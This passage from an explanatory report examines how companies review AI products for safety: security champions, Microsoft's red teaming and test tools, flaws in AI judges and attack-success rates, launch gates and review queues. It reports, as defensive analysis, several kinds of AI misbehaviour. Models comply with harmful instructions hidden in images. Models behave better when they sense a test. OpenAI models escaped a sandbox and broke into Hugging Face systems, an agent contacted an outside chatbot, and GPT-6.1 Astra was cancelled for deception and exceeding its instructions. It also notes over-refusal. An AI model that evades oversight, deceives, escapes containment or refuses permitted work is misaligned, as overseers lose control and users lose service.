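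Over the same period, the share of companies that let developers ask security experts questions in open chat channels rose by 29%, from about 31% to 41%. For a simple question, such a channel may replace a champion, and the answer comes from a specialist. But a channel only helps developers who realise they have a question, while a champion in a meeting can raise a problem that nobody else has noticed.

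### What Amazon's Security Guardians achieved

AWS has published results for its champions. It requires a central security engineer to review every new service and feature before launch, but says it was building more products than those engineers could review, so it trained volunteers in its product teams as champions. In an excerpt from another post, AWS describes having these champions, called Guardians, in each "two-pizza team", Amazon's term for a team small enough to share two pizzas.

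A Guardian starts work while the team is still considering what customers want. She helps to draw up a threat model, then reviews it with the central security team to find threats that have no countermeasure or that nobody has thought of. She checks that programmers build the countermeasures, and takes part in testing. Before the final review, she does an initial evaluation of the team's submission, including the design documents, threat model, scan results and readiness for penetration testing. A central engineer then does the final review and gives feedback on the Guardian's work. On the four questions, AWS shares the testing, keeps the final review with the central team, and leaves the Guardian's pay with the product team.

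AWS reports that when a Guardian was involved, reviews produced 22.5% fewer medium- or high-severity security findings, and reviewing a new service or feature took about 26.9% less time. It doesn't give the number of reviews behind these figures or explain whether "time" means hours of work or calendar days.

Suppose it means hours of work, and suppose the fictional company gets the same result. Its specialists spend 30,000 hours a year on review, so they would save about 8,000. If each of the 200 applications had a champion who spent 42 hours a year on general duties, and champions spent another four hours on each of 2,500 releases, they would work 18,400 hours in total. Product staff would therefore spend more than two hours for every specialist hour saved. That could still be worthwhile, because specialists are harder to hire and faults are cheaper to fix early, but AWS's claim that the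 approach scales "without needing to hire additional staff" leaves out these hours.

The bigger problem is that Guardians are volunteers. AWS began with people its security engineers already knew were interested in security, and it advises other companies to look for early adopters among teams that already make security a priority. Such teams would probably have had fewer findings even without the programme. Suppose teams with a keen volunteer averaged 7.75 findings per review before the programme started, and other teams averaged ten. A comparison of the two groups would show 22.5% fewer findings even if the training had no effect.

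The bias could also go in the opposite direction, because AWS suggests recruiting teams with high-risk products and teams that face long review delays, and both might have more findings than average. People outside AWS don't know how many teams of each kind took part, so they can't correct the figures.

The two results are also hard to interpret together. If Guardians fix faults early, the central engineer has fewer to find and her review is shorter, as AWS intends. But an engineer who trusts a Guardian may spend less time looking, and so find fewer faults even if just as many remain. Counting escapes would help separate these explanations, because the first would be much more likely if the Guardians' products also had fewer faults after launch.

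A company could run a fairer test with little effort. If 100 teams volunteered, it could train champions in 50 of them, chosen at random, and make the other 50 wait six months. All 100 would be keen, so a difference between the groups would be much better evidence of the champions' effect. The central engineers shouldn't know which teams had champions, though that would be hard if champions normally attend the review.

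Volunteers also lose interest. AWS awards Guardians coloured belts, as in martial arts, and sends senior leaders a quarterly newsletter about how many reviews each Guardian has completed and what they achieved. It also gives Guardians figures to show their managers. AWS doesn't decide Guardians' promotions, but it can make their security work visible to the people who do. Counting reviews may make a Guardian who completes 12 quick ones look better than one who spends a month on a single dangerous product.

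### What responsible AI staff have told interviewers

Interview studies show what these arrangements are like for the people who work in them. The samples are small and self-selected, so the studies are better at identifying problems than at measuring how common they are.

In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) studied "ethics owners", the people technology companies had made responsible for ethics. They found that ethics owners worked within the industry's own assumptions: that talented insiders can work out the right answer, that problems have technical solutions, and that ethics has to fit what the market rewards. This qualifies the argument that central teams are more independent, because a reviewer who doesn't answer to a product manager may still share the manager's outlook.

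Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Many said that their companies acted mainly in response to outside pressure, and that responsible AI work depended on individual initiative and counted for little in their performance assessments. A champion whose manager doesn't value the role is in the same position. AWS's belts and newsletters can be seen as an attempt to solve this problem, but they are a weaker reward than a promotion.

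Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* and identified three obstacles. Product launches took priority over ethics, ethical problems were hard to express in the metrics companies use to set goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that staff relied on. People who raised concerns often took a personal risk, especially those from marginalised groups. The finding about reorganisations is relevant to Google's changes in 2024, because even if every reviewer kept her job, product managers would have had to find out again whom to call.

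Companies have since changed some of the conditions these people described. A mandatory launch gate makes it harder for a team to ignore a reviewer, and automatic evaluations produce the kind of numbers managers are used to. Neither removes the personal risk, and a gate could increase it, because a reviewer who can block a launch will get the blame for the delay.

Schnitzer and colleagues' 2026 study of an online classification form suggests that product staff want help from specialists but seldom ask for it. A central team that waits for questions may hear from few of the people who need it. Champions could help by asking product staff whether they need support, if their managers give them time. At AWS's rate, a champion who takes part in one review a month needs 7.5 hours for it, or about one working day, and is unlikely to contribute much if her manager won't plan for that time.

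## Testing many products with shared tools and a small red team

Reviewers in central teams and product groups depend on test results, which a company with thousands of releases gets mostly in two ways. In standard measurement, the company runs the same known tests on many products and compares the scores. In red teaming, people or tools imitate attackers or unlucky users to look for failures that nobody has listed yet, but there is usually time to do this for only a few products.

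For the email summariser, standard measurement might mean running the same 50 prompt injections used on every other product that reads mail, and reporting that four got through. A red teamer would use the product for a few days and look for other ways in. She might notice that the summariser also reads calendar invitations, which a stranger can fill with text and which none of the 50 tests include. She couldn't tell from this how often customers would run into the problem or whether the company's other applications share it. To find out, somebody would have to add calendar invitations to the standard tests.

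Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, draw the same distinction between standard tests and red teaming. At Microsoft, where they work, separate teams do the two jobs. Standard tests make products easy to compare but measure only harms that people already understand. Red teaming can find new kinds of harm but takes much more human effort. If one exercise took three people two weeks, covering the fictional company's 200 applications once would take 6,000 working days, or about 27 people for a year. Repeating it after each of the shared model's six yearly changes would take more than 160 people.

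### How Microsoft's red team chooses what to attack

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, at first to look for ordinary security flaws and for ways to fool older machine-learning models. From 2021 to October 2024 the team carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Some were models, typically hosted in the cloud, and the others were copilots, plugins and other applications or features with a model inside, which the team calls systems. In 2021 the operations mostly tested application security. The team has since put more of its effort into testing for harmful content, though it still tries to steal data and passwords.

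The team first identifies the harm someone could suffer by asking what the system can do and where people will use it. It then works backwards to the attacks that might cause that harm.

The first question can save a lot of work. If a small model can't read a particular code, it can't obey instructions hidden in it, so there is little point in testing for that. More capable models need more tests. In Microsoft's Phi-3 family, the larger models were generally better at following instructions, which makes them more useful but may also make it easier to persuade them to ignore their safety training. The second question separates products that share a model, such as the fictional story writer and hospital summariser.

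Because the team starts from possible harms, it also tests how products respond to users who mean no harm. In recent operations, testers held long conversations with chatbots while playing people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who intended to hurt themselves. In another operation, they asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without mentioning gender, sent each prompt 50 times, and labelled the results by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user gets it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, but most research assumes an attacker.

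The team found some problems that a set of standard prompts would miss. One vision model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the instructions were in a picture, so it would have scored well on a text-only test. A video application used an outdated software component that could have let an attacker reach the company's internal systems with a malicious file. No list of harmful questions would have revealed this more conventional flaw, because it wasn't in the model.

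The red team's job is only to find risks, and product teams have the staff and budget to fix them. In the video case, the people running the service updated the component and cut it off from the network. This division frees a small team to test the next product, and the testers have no repairs of their own to defend. But a repair may fail or cause a new problem, so somebody has to attack the product again. Microsoft did this with Phi-3, alternating between attacks and repairs for several rounds. Retesting also takes the red team's time. If each product needs one retest that takes half as long as the original exercise, a team with time for 90 exercises can cover only 60 products.

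### What PyRIT automates

As Microsoft built more AI products and each one could do more, fully manual testing became impractical. For example, testing one product for 20 kinds of harm, with ten wordings of each request in four languages and ten repeats of each, would take 8,000 conversations. At two minutes each, that is about 267 hours of typing and reading.

The team therefore built PyRIT, a tool that other organisations can also use for free. It contains sets of prompts, converters that reword or encode them, automatic strategies for steering a conversation towards a forbidden answer, and scorers that check the model's output, including images. A person sets the goal and chooses the components. PyRIT can also send the same prompt many times, which helps testers estimate how often a failure occurs.

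People still have to decide which harms matter and, in many cases, whether an answer is harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an AI scorer works well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but is less reliable in fields like medicine and cybersecurity, where the team has had to ask experts. Language is another difficulty. The team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that safety training only in English carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. But all four languages have plenty of training text, and the team doesn't know whether the result holds for languages that have little.

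### More exercises in 2025

Microsoft's red team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, which Microsoft describes as a 1.5-fold increase on the year before. That implies about 67 in 2024, so most of the roughly 80 operations the team had counted since 2021 must have been recent, unless it has changed what it counts. Microsoft also worked with ten outside firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and has started an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents.

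Google reports that its Content Adversarial Red Team completed over 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and agents. Neither company explains how much work an exercise or an operation involves, so these totals don't show which company tests more.

Google's specialists test without a script, and automated tools then search more widely. For the agent in the Chrome browser, security researchers write a varied set of attacks, and language models expand on them. This produces far more attacks than the researchers could write, but the new ones probably resemble the originals, so the method depends on how varied the first set was. Google has also built an imitation of the web where it can test its agents against current attacks without touching real sites or risking real money.

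### Central test platforms and ASSERT

A central test platform lets a company write a test once and run it on many products. Microsoft has recently expanded its internal platform with public benchmarks on subjects including hazardous content, AI companionship, biology research and the fair representation of people. It has also built software that helps create tests from a written definition of a risk, with policy and subject experts checking the work.

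Shared tests are poor at checking rules that apply to only one product. A customer-service agent could score very well on accuracy and politeness while paying refunds that the company doesn't allow. To address this, Microsoft (2026) announced ASSERT, a free tool that turns written rules into tests, at its Build developer conference on 2 June.

Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* explains how ASSERT tests a product. A team first describes in ordinary language how its product should behave. ASSERT turns the description into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which people can correct before the next stage. It then generates test conversations for different kinds of users and tasks, runs them on the product, and records what the product did as well as what it wrote. Finally, an AI judge, a model that rates another system's output, grades each conversation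 and cites the rule behind its verdict.

In Microsoft's example, a travel-planning agent broke its rules in three of five test scenarios (60%) and refused reasonable requests in two (40%). Percentages from so few scenarios mean little, but the example shows why the two scores should stay separate. A team that reduced rule-breaking by making the agent more cautious could also make it refuse reasonable requests more often.

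Microsoft compared ASSERT with an in-house method on five behaviours and three models. ASSERT's tests covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour and found about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting. They included about half as many cases in which every model behaved the same way, which are useless for telling models apart. The gains are useful but modest, and Microsoft chose both the comparison method and the measure of coverage. Microsoft also warns that vaguely written rules lead to vague tests, and that invented conversations can miss failures that occur only in real use.

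### How Microsoft tested its image models

Microsoft combined several kinds of test on its two image models. It first tested MAI-Image-1, launched in autumn 2025, without filters and confirmed that hostile prompts could produce some harmful images. It then switched on filters for prompts and images, tested the model again with its own collection of hostile prompts, and added detectors for the borderline cases that still got through. On a public benchmark, only highly ambiguous cases got past the improved filters.

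A final review that looked only at child safety found another risk. The model could put children in a picture when the prompt only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". The developers made the filter stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures.

After that launch, the team built a testing platform just for its image models, to complement the central tests. MAI-Image-2, launched in spring 2026, kept the first model's filters and went through three kinds of check.

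| Check on MAI-Image-2 | What it could find | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Product-specific tests | Known weaknesses of these models, across many generated scenarios | Harms that the scenarios don't describe |
| Manual review of over 2,000 pictures | Odd or disturbing pictures that fit no filter's categories | Rare failures, and those that only a determined attacker would cause |
| Central tests before release on Foundry | Risks common to image generators | Problems in a particular customer's application |

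Manual reviewers found a very small number of potentially harmful pictures, such as one of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. An automatic filter would have trouble with that picture, because nothing in it is forbidden and a person has to decide whether it is disturbing. Further tests produced similar pictures only occasionally, so the team attributed them to random variation and rated the model's risk as low.

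That conclusion is reasonable for serious failures that happen often, but 2,000 pictures can't rule out rare ones. Even if the reviewers had found nothing, the true failure rate could still have been one in 700, or over 1,400 bad pictures per million. The pictures also came from private benchmarking, and attackers would presumably have used nastier prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses the general problem of rare failures and warns that more data won't fill some gaps in the evidence. For example, more pictures of the same kind would have narrowed the estimate for ordinary prompts but added little evidence about attackers.

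### When red-team scores can be compared

A company that tests many products will want to rank them, usually by attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They also work at Microsoft, so this is partly internal criticism.

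One reason is that testers count success in different ways. In a published comparison of two attack methods, one scored 89% and the other 31%. But the researchers picked the most promising of 392 answers to each harmful request for the first method, and took only one answer for the second. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could achieve by putting 160 supposedly harmful questions to Llama 2 7B, an old model from Meta. They used no attack technique but asked each question 50 times, at a setting that makes answers more random. The model gave at least one answer that counted as harmful to 83% of the questions. In the study that the questions came from, the same model had answered 31% when asked once and 88% under the best of 17 attack methods. The two studies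 used different judges, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but the best attack may have achieved very little more than asking repeatedly.

Both ways of counting are legitimate. A reviewer should look at the rate after many tries if she is worried about attackers with unlimited time, and at the rate for a single try if she is worried about ordinary customers. She goes wrong only if one product team reports the first rate and another the second, which could easily happen if 200 teams choose their own settings in PyRIT.

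The questions may also be poor. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten of the 160 that were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they found that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, might in seven, and would not in two. Another supposedly harmful question asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers it helpfully gets a worse safety score, so a team that wants a better score has a reason to make its product refuse.

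### How AI judges distort the results

Nobody can read the answers to thousands of prompts for every product, so shared platforms rely on AI judges, though letting AI approve a release is a further step. Even a judge that is equally accurate on two products can rank them wrongly. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both produce harmful answers half the time and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's answers. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers from each system.

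| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers the judge flags, out of 500 | 380 | 450 |
| Harmless answers the judge flags, out of 500 | 80 | 150 |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much worse only because the judge is stricter with it. This can happen in practice, as earlier researchers found when judges often misclassified one type of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models. The remedy is to have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each product separately. Checking 100 answers from each of 200 applications, at a minute per answer, would take about 333 hours. The fictional company could do that once or twice a year, but not after every model change.

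When Microsoft compared ASSERT's judges with people, the judges typically agreed with them on 80–90% of cases, while people agreed with each other on about 90%. This level of agreement is good for frequent faults but much less useful for rare ones because of false alarms, which also affect triage questionnaires. If a judge correctly classifies 90% of harmful answers and 90% of harmless ones, a product that gives ten harmful answers in 1,000 will have a measured rate of 10.8%. If the team then fixes four-fifths of the fault, the measured rate falls only to 10.2%, and the reviewer may conclude that the fix did nothing.

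*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that an AI judge's agreement with people can be misleading when a case has more than one reasonable answer. For example, a person and an AI judge might both think that a sarcastic reply could count as either toxic or harmless. If the form allows only one answer, the person may choose "harmless" and the judge "toxic", so they appear to disagree although they see the reply in the same way. Two raters who see the reply differently can also appear to agree.

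The researchers tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, such as whether a text was toxic or factually consistent. They chose the best judge by the usual method, which compares single answers, and by their own, which counts every answer a rater considers reasonable. Judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse on the jobs they were meant for, such as filtering content or estimating how common a fault was. In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), choosing the wrong judge in one case added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent texts.

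These are the worst cases, and on some tasks both methods chose the same judge. The researchers also lacked data on which answers people would have found reasonable, so they tried a range of assumptions, and the size of the effect depends partly on those. The remedies are still worthwhile because they take little effort. A company can add a clearly defined "maybe" to the form, or ask people to mark every reasonable answer for a small sample of items. In the study, 100 such items were enough to choose a judge almost as well as with complete data.

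### Models that behave differently in tests

Even a well-designed test with an accurate judge can mislead if the product behaves differently when its model picks up signs of a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 37 open models, which anyone can download. In one experiment, they gave 35 of the models 200 harmful requests, some with an added sentence about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests and 13.2% of those with a sentence stating that a grader would assess the answer.

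Telling models in this way that they are being tested would therefore make the average model look safer than it is. The experiment's result also depended heavily on the scoring method. A simple keyword search found almost no difference between the two conditions, and the gap appeared only when an AI judge read the answers.

When the added sentence stated that the situation was real, compliance fell even further, to 12.2%. This suggests that the models don't behave well only when they think they are being tested. Perhaps any hint that the answer matters makes them more careful. The effects also varied widely between models. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points but had little effect on the average.

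Nayan and colleagues also asked each model to tell test conversations from real ones. Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance, but even the best did worse than people. Many seemed to rely on format, and two that had done fairly well fell to about chance when real conversations could also look like benchmark questions. Most of the models were small, and larger ones did slightly better. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that all of them represent test prompts differently from ordinary ones in at least some layers. However, a model can represent this difference without acting on it. The paper also cites reports of evaluation awareness from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the problem isn't limited to open models.

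Companies can make tests harder to recognise by running them inside the finished product, with its normal instructions and realistic emails or documents. They can also measure how much signs of a test change a product's behaviour by sending the same harmful requests with and without those signs. On a shared platform, this would roughly double the computing cost but take very little staff time. If a product does five points better when the test is obvious, the reviewer should rely on the worse score.

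## Who can stop a release, and on what grounds

Test results protect customers only if somebody can act on them. A reviewer who finds that an email summariser includes attackers' links in its summaries can ask for a change, but the team can ignore her if it doesn't need her approval to launch.

### The five parts of a launch gate

To work, a launch gate, the checkpoint that no release can pass without a recorded approval, needs five parts.

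| Part | In the summariser's gate | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A stated criterion | None of the 50 test prompt injections may succeed | The team and the reviewer argue about whether four successes are acceptable |
| Required evidence | Test results for the version that will launch | The reviewer has to take the team's word |
| A person with authority to refuse | A named reviewer on the central team | A bad result doesn't delay anything |
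| A block | The release software won't send the feature to customers without an approval on file | The team can launch without asking |
| A record of exceptions | A list of unmet requirements, with reasons and names | Nobody knows which risks the company has accepted |

A safety review is only advisory if nobody has the authority to refuse a release, or if nothing blocks the launch after a refusal. Advisory review can still be useful, and most teams may follow it. It differs visibly from binding review only when a team and a reviewer disagree, so many approvals are poor evidence that reviewers can stop a release. The last release they refused, and whether it launched anyway, is better evidence.

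A block can also be procedural, such as a rule that operations staff must see a signature before they switch a feature on. This costs less than a block built into software, but it depends on staff following the rule even when they are busy.

Microsoft also uses the term "approval gate" for a pause in which an agent asks its user for approval before doing something sensitive, such as sending an email. This pause protects against a single bad action, unlike a launch gate, which controls whether customers get the agent.

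OpenAI supplied the model for Bing's chatbot but apparently couldn't stop Microsoft from putting it in the search engine. According to Siasat's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI warned that it might take time to reduce the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft launched it anyway in February 2023. That month the chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he was not happily married, as Fortune (2023) recounts, and Microsoft limited its responses.

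### What happened when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India

On paper, the two companies already had something closer to a mandatory check before release. Microsoft describes a joint Deployment Safety Board in an account of its safety policies, and the board's procedures date from 2021. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before either company used it in a product.

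In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. They report that users did not know which model they were talking to and that OpenAI had advised against the test. Microsoft first denied the story, then confirmed it.

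The central fact is fairly secure because Microsoft confirmed it. Whether OpenAI advised against the test is less certain, because that claim rests on the magazine's reporting. The test's effect on users is also unclear. Fortune reports that people in India seem to have encountered the chatbot months before its public launch. But Microsoft said in 2023 that it had tested earlier models there too, so a strange answer that an Indian user received in 2022 didn't necessarily come from GPT-4. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing the tests of those earlier models at first.

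The board had a criterion and a procedure for collecting evidence, but it had no technical means of blocking a release. Microsoft ran Bing and could switch on a new model for Indian users without any action by the board. If Microsoft had needed a code from the board to activate the model, it would have had to ask for approval or knowingly bypass the control.

Microsoft's staff may also have thought of the test as an experiment rather than a release. But people outside the company were already using the product, and a gate just before the public launch would have come too late for them. A company should place its first gate before anyone outside the company uses the product.

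### Why Microsoft delayed Recall

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that took a picture of the screen every few seconds so users could search for anything they had seen. Microsoft planned to launch it on new computers on 18 June. Security researchers, including the former Microsoft employee Kevin Beaumont, got hold of it early and found it kept the text from the pictures in a database that malicious software could easily copy.

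On 7 June 2024 Microsoft said it would leave Recall off by default, encrypt its database more strongly and require users to prove their identity before searching it. On 13 June, five days before the planned launch, Microsoft postponed the general release. Volunteer testers got Recall in November, and other users in April 2025.

Outside criticism forced the delay. Microsoft was days away from its announced launch date, so any objection to the database from an internal reviewer hadn't stopped the launch. The timing probably helped the critics, because the US Cyber Safety Review Board had condemned Microsoft's security culture only that April.

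A board failed to stop the Indian test despite its formal role, while researchers without one delayed Recall. Publicity explains much of the difference, since Microsoft had advertised Recall but kept the Indian test quiet. Publicity is still a poor substitute for a formal approval step, because it usually comes late and outsiders could not examine 2,500 releases a year even if they heard about all of them.

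### Phased release as a series of gates

In a phased release, a company gives a product to a small group first and then to larger ones. Each expansion can have its own gate, where the reviewer can use evidence from real customers that tests before launch could not have provided.

Copilot Cowork, for example, was in early access from late March to June 2026. Microsoft says this limited how many people were exposed while the team looked for problems and checked that its safeguards worked. MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose model, began in a private preview with selected customers, then went through broader testing before its public preview in August.

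Copilot Health opened in May 2026 to selected adults in the United States. Microsoft chose users who resembled the people in its earlier research, which makes sense because the findings apply best to similar people. The company would need new evidence, and therefore another release review, before opening the product to teenagers or in a country with a different health system.

However, a release phase works as a gate only if the team would delay the general release because of what early users report. Microsoft doesn't state what result would have kept Cowork in early access beyond June.

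A small first phase can also miss serious faults. If the email summariser will handle a million requests a day after full launch, giving it to 1% of customers for two weeks produces about 140,000 requests. A fault that occurs once in 50,000 requests has about a 94% chance of occurring in that time. But if only one affected customer in ten complains, the company has about a 24% chance of receiving any complaints. After the full launch, the same fault would affect about 20 requests a day.

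A first phase with few reported problems is weak evidence that the feature is safe unless somebody also checks a sample of the summaries. It is even weaker evidence that the feature can withstand attacks, because attackers have little reason to spend time on a feature that hardly anyone uses.

### OpenAI's reviews before staff use and before release

Employees are often a product's first users, so a company can also require a safety review before they get access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides an advanced model's life into three stages: research in an isolated environment, use by OpenAI's staff, and release to the public. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that also covers its safeguards. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises the document in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

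A model in staff use at OpenAI can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around safety restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how it behaves. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests, including automated attacks, and reviews the alerts that its monitoring produced during staff use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models before release.

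OpenAI tightened its rules after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, its models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI didn't plan to release the main model involved, so a required check before public launch would never have applied to it.

OpenAI also has a technical block for models that are already running. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and the output also stops if that system fails. Blocking releases when the approval software is down is similarly useful at a launch gate, because otherwise a team that is short of time can wait for a fault.

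A fast block doesn't help until somebody decides to use it. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but that the job was stopped only after two and a half hours. Even an instant block would have shortened that time only slightly.

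The evidence these reviews need is still being worked out. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before certain kinds of advanced training run continue. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration.

OpenAI has some definite criteria for release, such as its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model that reaches this level can still be released, but it needs stronger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached it because, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the same month.

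OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model's alignment results were poor. Compared with earlier models, it was more likely to deceive and to exceed its instructions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. Cancelling a model with that much promise is much better evidence that safety review can stop a release than a record of approvals, however long.

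### Who should hold the veto

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version before the company began rewriting it in August 2026, has a Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision to approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. By the five-part definition, the leadership therefore holds the veto.

There are good arguments for leaving the release decision with an executive. She is responsible for the whole product and can see the drawbacks of delay, some of which affect safety. If a new version of a document summariser fixes a leak of confidential drafts, customers remain exposed to the leak while that version is in review. A reviewer who is blamed for unsafe releases but never for delays has a reason to refuse too often. Product managers may also take less care if they think safety is the reviewer's job.

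The argument for an independent reviewer is that the executive, like the product team, has usually promised someone that the product will launch. Her division also gets the revenue if the product succeeds, while much of the harm from a bad launch falls on customers and the rest of the company.

An independent veto matters more for releases whose mistakes the company may not be able to undo, including agents that can delete files or spend money. If an email summariser makes angry messages sound too polite, the team can correct it the next week, so an executive could reasonably decide to launch it. But Microsoft can't take back Fara-7B, its small model for operating a computer, from people who have already downloaded it.

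A company can also let the reviewer refuse a release but allow an executive to overrule the refusal in writing. The executive would be senior to both the reviewer and the product team and come from outside the product division. A refused product would stay unreleased unless the executive overruled the refusal. If reviewers refused 5% of 2,500 releases a year and teams appealed against a fifth of the refusals, the executive would hear 25 appeals a year, or about one every two weeks. Having to sign each approval should make the executive think harder about the weak cases.

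Some critics don't think the company should have the final say. Jackson credits OpenAI for scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomes the decision but wants a way to find out how OpenAI made it, as well as independent oversight of such choices. Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's, finds the debate odd, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

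The critics have a strong point about the most capable models, because even an independent reviewer inside a company works for a chief executive who can change her job or her criteria. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its safety rules to tighten its controls. Because the company sets these rules itself, it could also loosen them.

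OpenAI has since announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, will independently evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. This should produce better evidence, but evaluating a model does not by itself give an organisation the power to stop its release.

An outside veto would be much harder to apply to ordinary products. A regulator could examine a few advanced models a year in depth, but not 2,500 features from one company. Someone inside the company would still need the power to stop the release of the email summariser.

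### Why a nearly full gate becomes slow

Whoever holds the veto, releases have to wait for a decision. A simple model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average time a submission spends in review, including the wait:

mean time in review = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of reviews the team can complete in a week, and arrivals are the submissions it receives in a week. The fictional company's 2,500 releases a year come to about 50 a week.

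| Capacity per week | Share of time reviewers are busy | Mean time in review | Average number of releases in review or waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | Half a working day | 5 |
| 55 | 91% | One working day (a fifth of a week) | 10 |
| 52 | 96% | Two and a half working days | 25 |
| 51 | 98% | Five working days (a full week) | 50 |

Cutting capacity from 55 to 51, or about 7%, makes the average release take five times as long. A queue forms even though the team can handle more submissions than it receives, because they arrive unevenly and reviewers can't save idle hours from a quiet day for a busy one. The less spare capacity they have, the longer they take to clear the backlog after a busy day.

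The formula assumes that submissions arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most reviews are short but a few are very long (an exponential distribution), and that nobody gives up waiting. It also treats the team as a single reviewer who takes submissions in order. With 20 specialists working in parallel, each review would take longer and the wait would be somewhat shorter, but it would still rise steeply as capacity approached 50.

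Real queues can easily be worse, because product teams tend to submit their work together, for instance just before a big conference. If submissions rose from 50 to 54 a week and stayed there, a team that can review 55 a week would also take a week on average.

Refusals also add to the queue. If a team receives 50 new submissions a week, one in ten fails and comes back, and resubmissions fail at the same rate, the team has to review about 55.6 submissions a week. If it can review only 55, the queue grows for as long as this continues. A company that plans its staffing around first submissions unintentionally makes it very hard for reviewers to refuse anything.

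Review delays create pressure for exceptions. At a capacity of 51 reviews a week, about one release in seven spends more than two weeks in review, so some managers will miss their launch dates through no fault of their own. If two of the 50 weekly submissions get permission to launch without review, the average time for the rest falls from five working days to less than two. Everyone in the queue benefits immediately, as do the reviewers, while any harm from the two unreviewed releases comes later. Reviewers could reduce the average time even more by making every review about 7% shorter, and nobody would record that as an exception.

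The obvious remedy is to keep spare review capacity, although a manager may think a team that is idle 17% of the time wastes money. Reviewers can spend that time on work that can wait, such as auditing forms that triage has cleared.

### Exceptions that never expire

An exception is permission to launch without meeting a requirement. Some are sensible. If the summariser's Icelandic tests won't be ready until next month, the company can launch in English now. An absolute rule would only delay a feature that most customers could safely use.

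A useful record of an exception includes the unmet requirement, the reason for the exception, who approved it, any temporary safeguard and the date it expires. Someone other than the person who requested the exception should approve it.

It is easy to grant an exception without an end date. If the fictional company grants exceptions to 5% of its releases, or 125 a year, and none expires, it will have 500 after four years, and probably nobody will reread them all. If teams meet each missing requirement within three months, only about 31 exceptions will be open at any time, few enough for one person to track.

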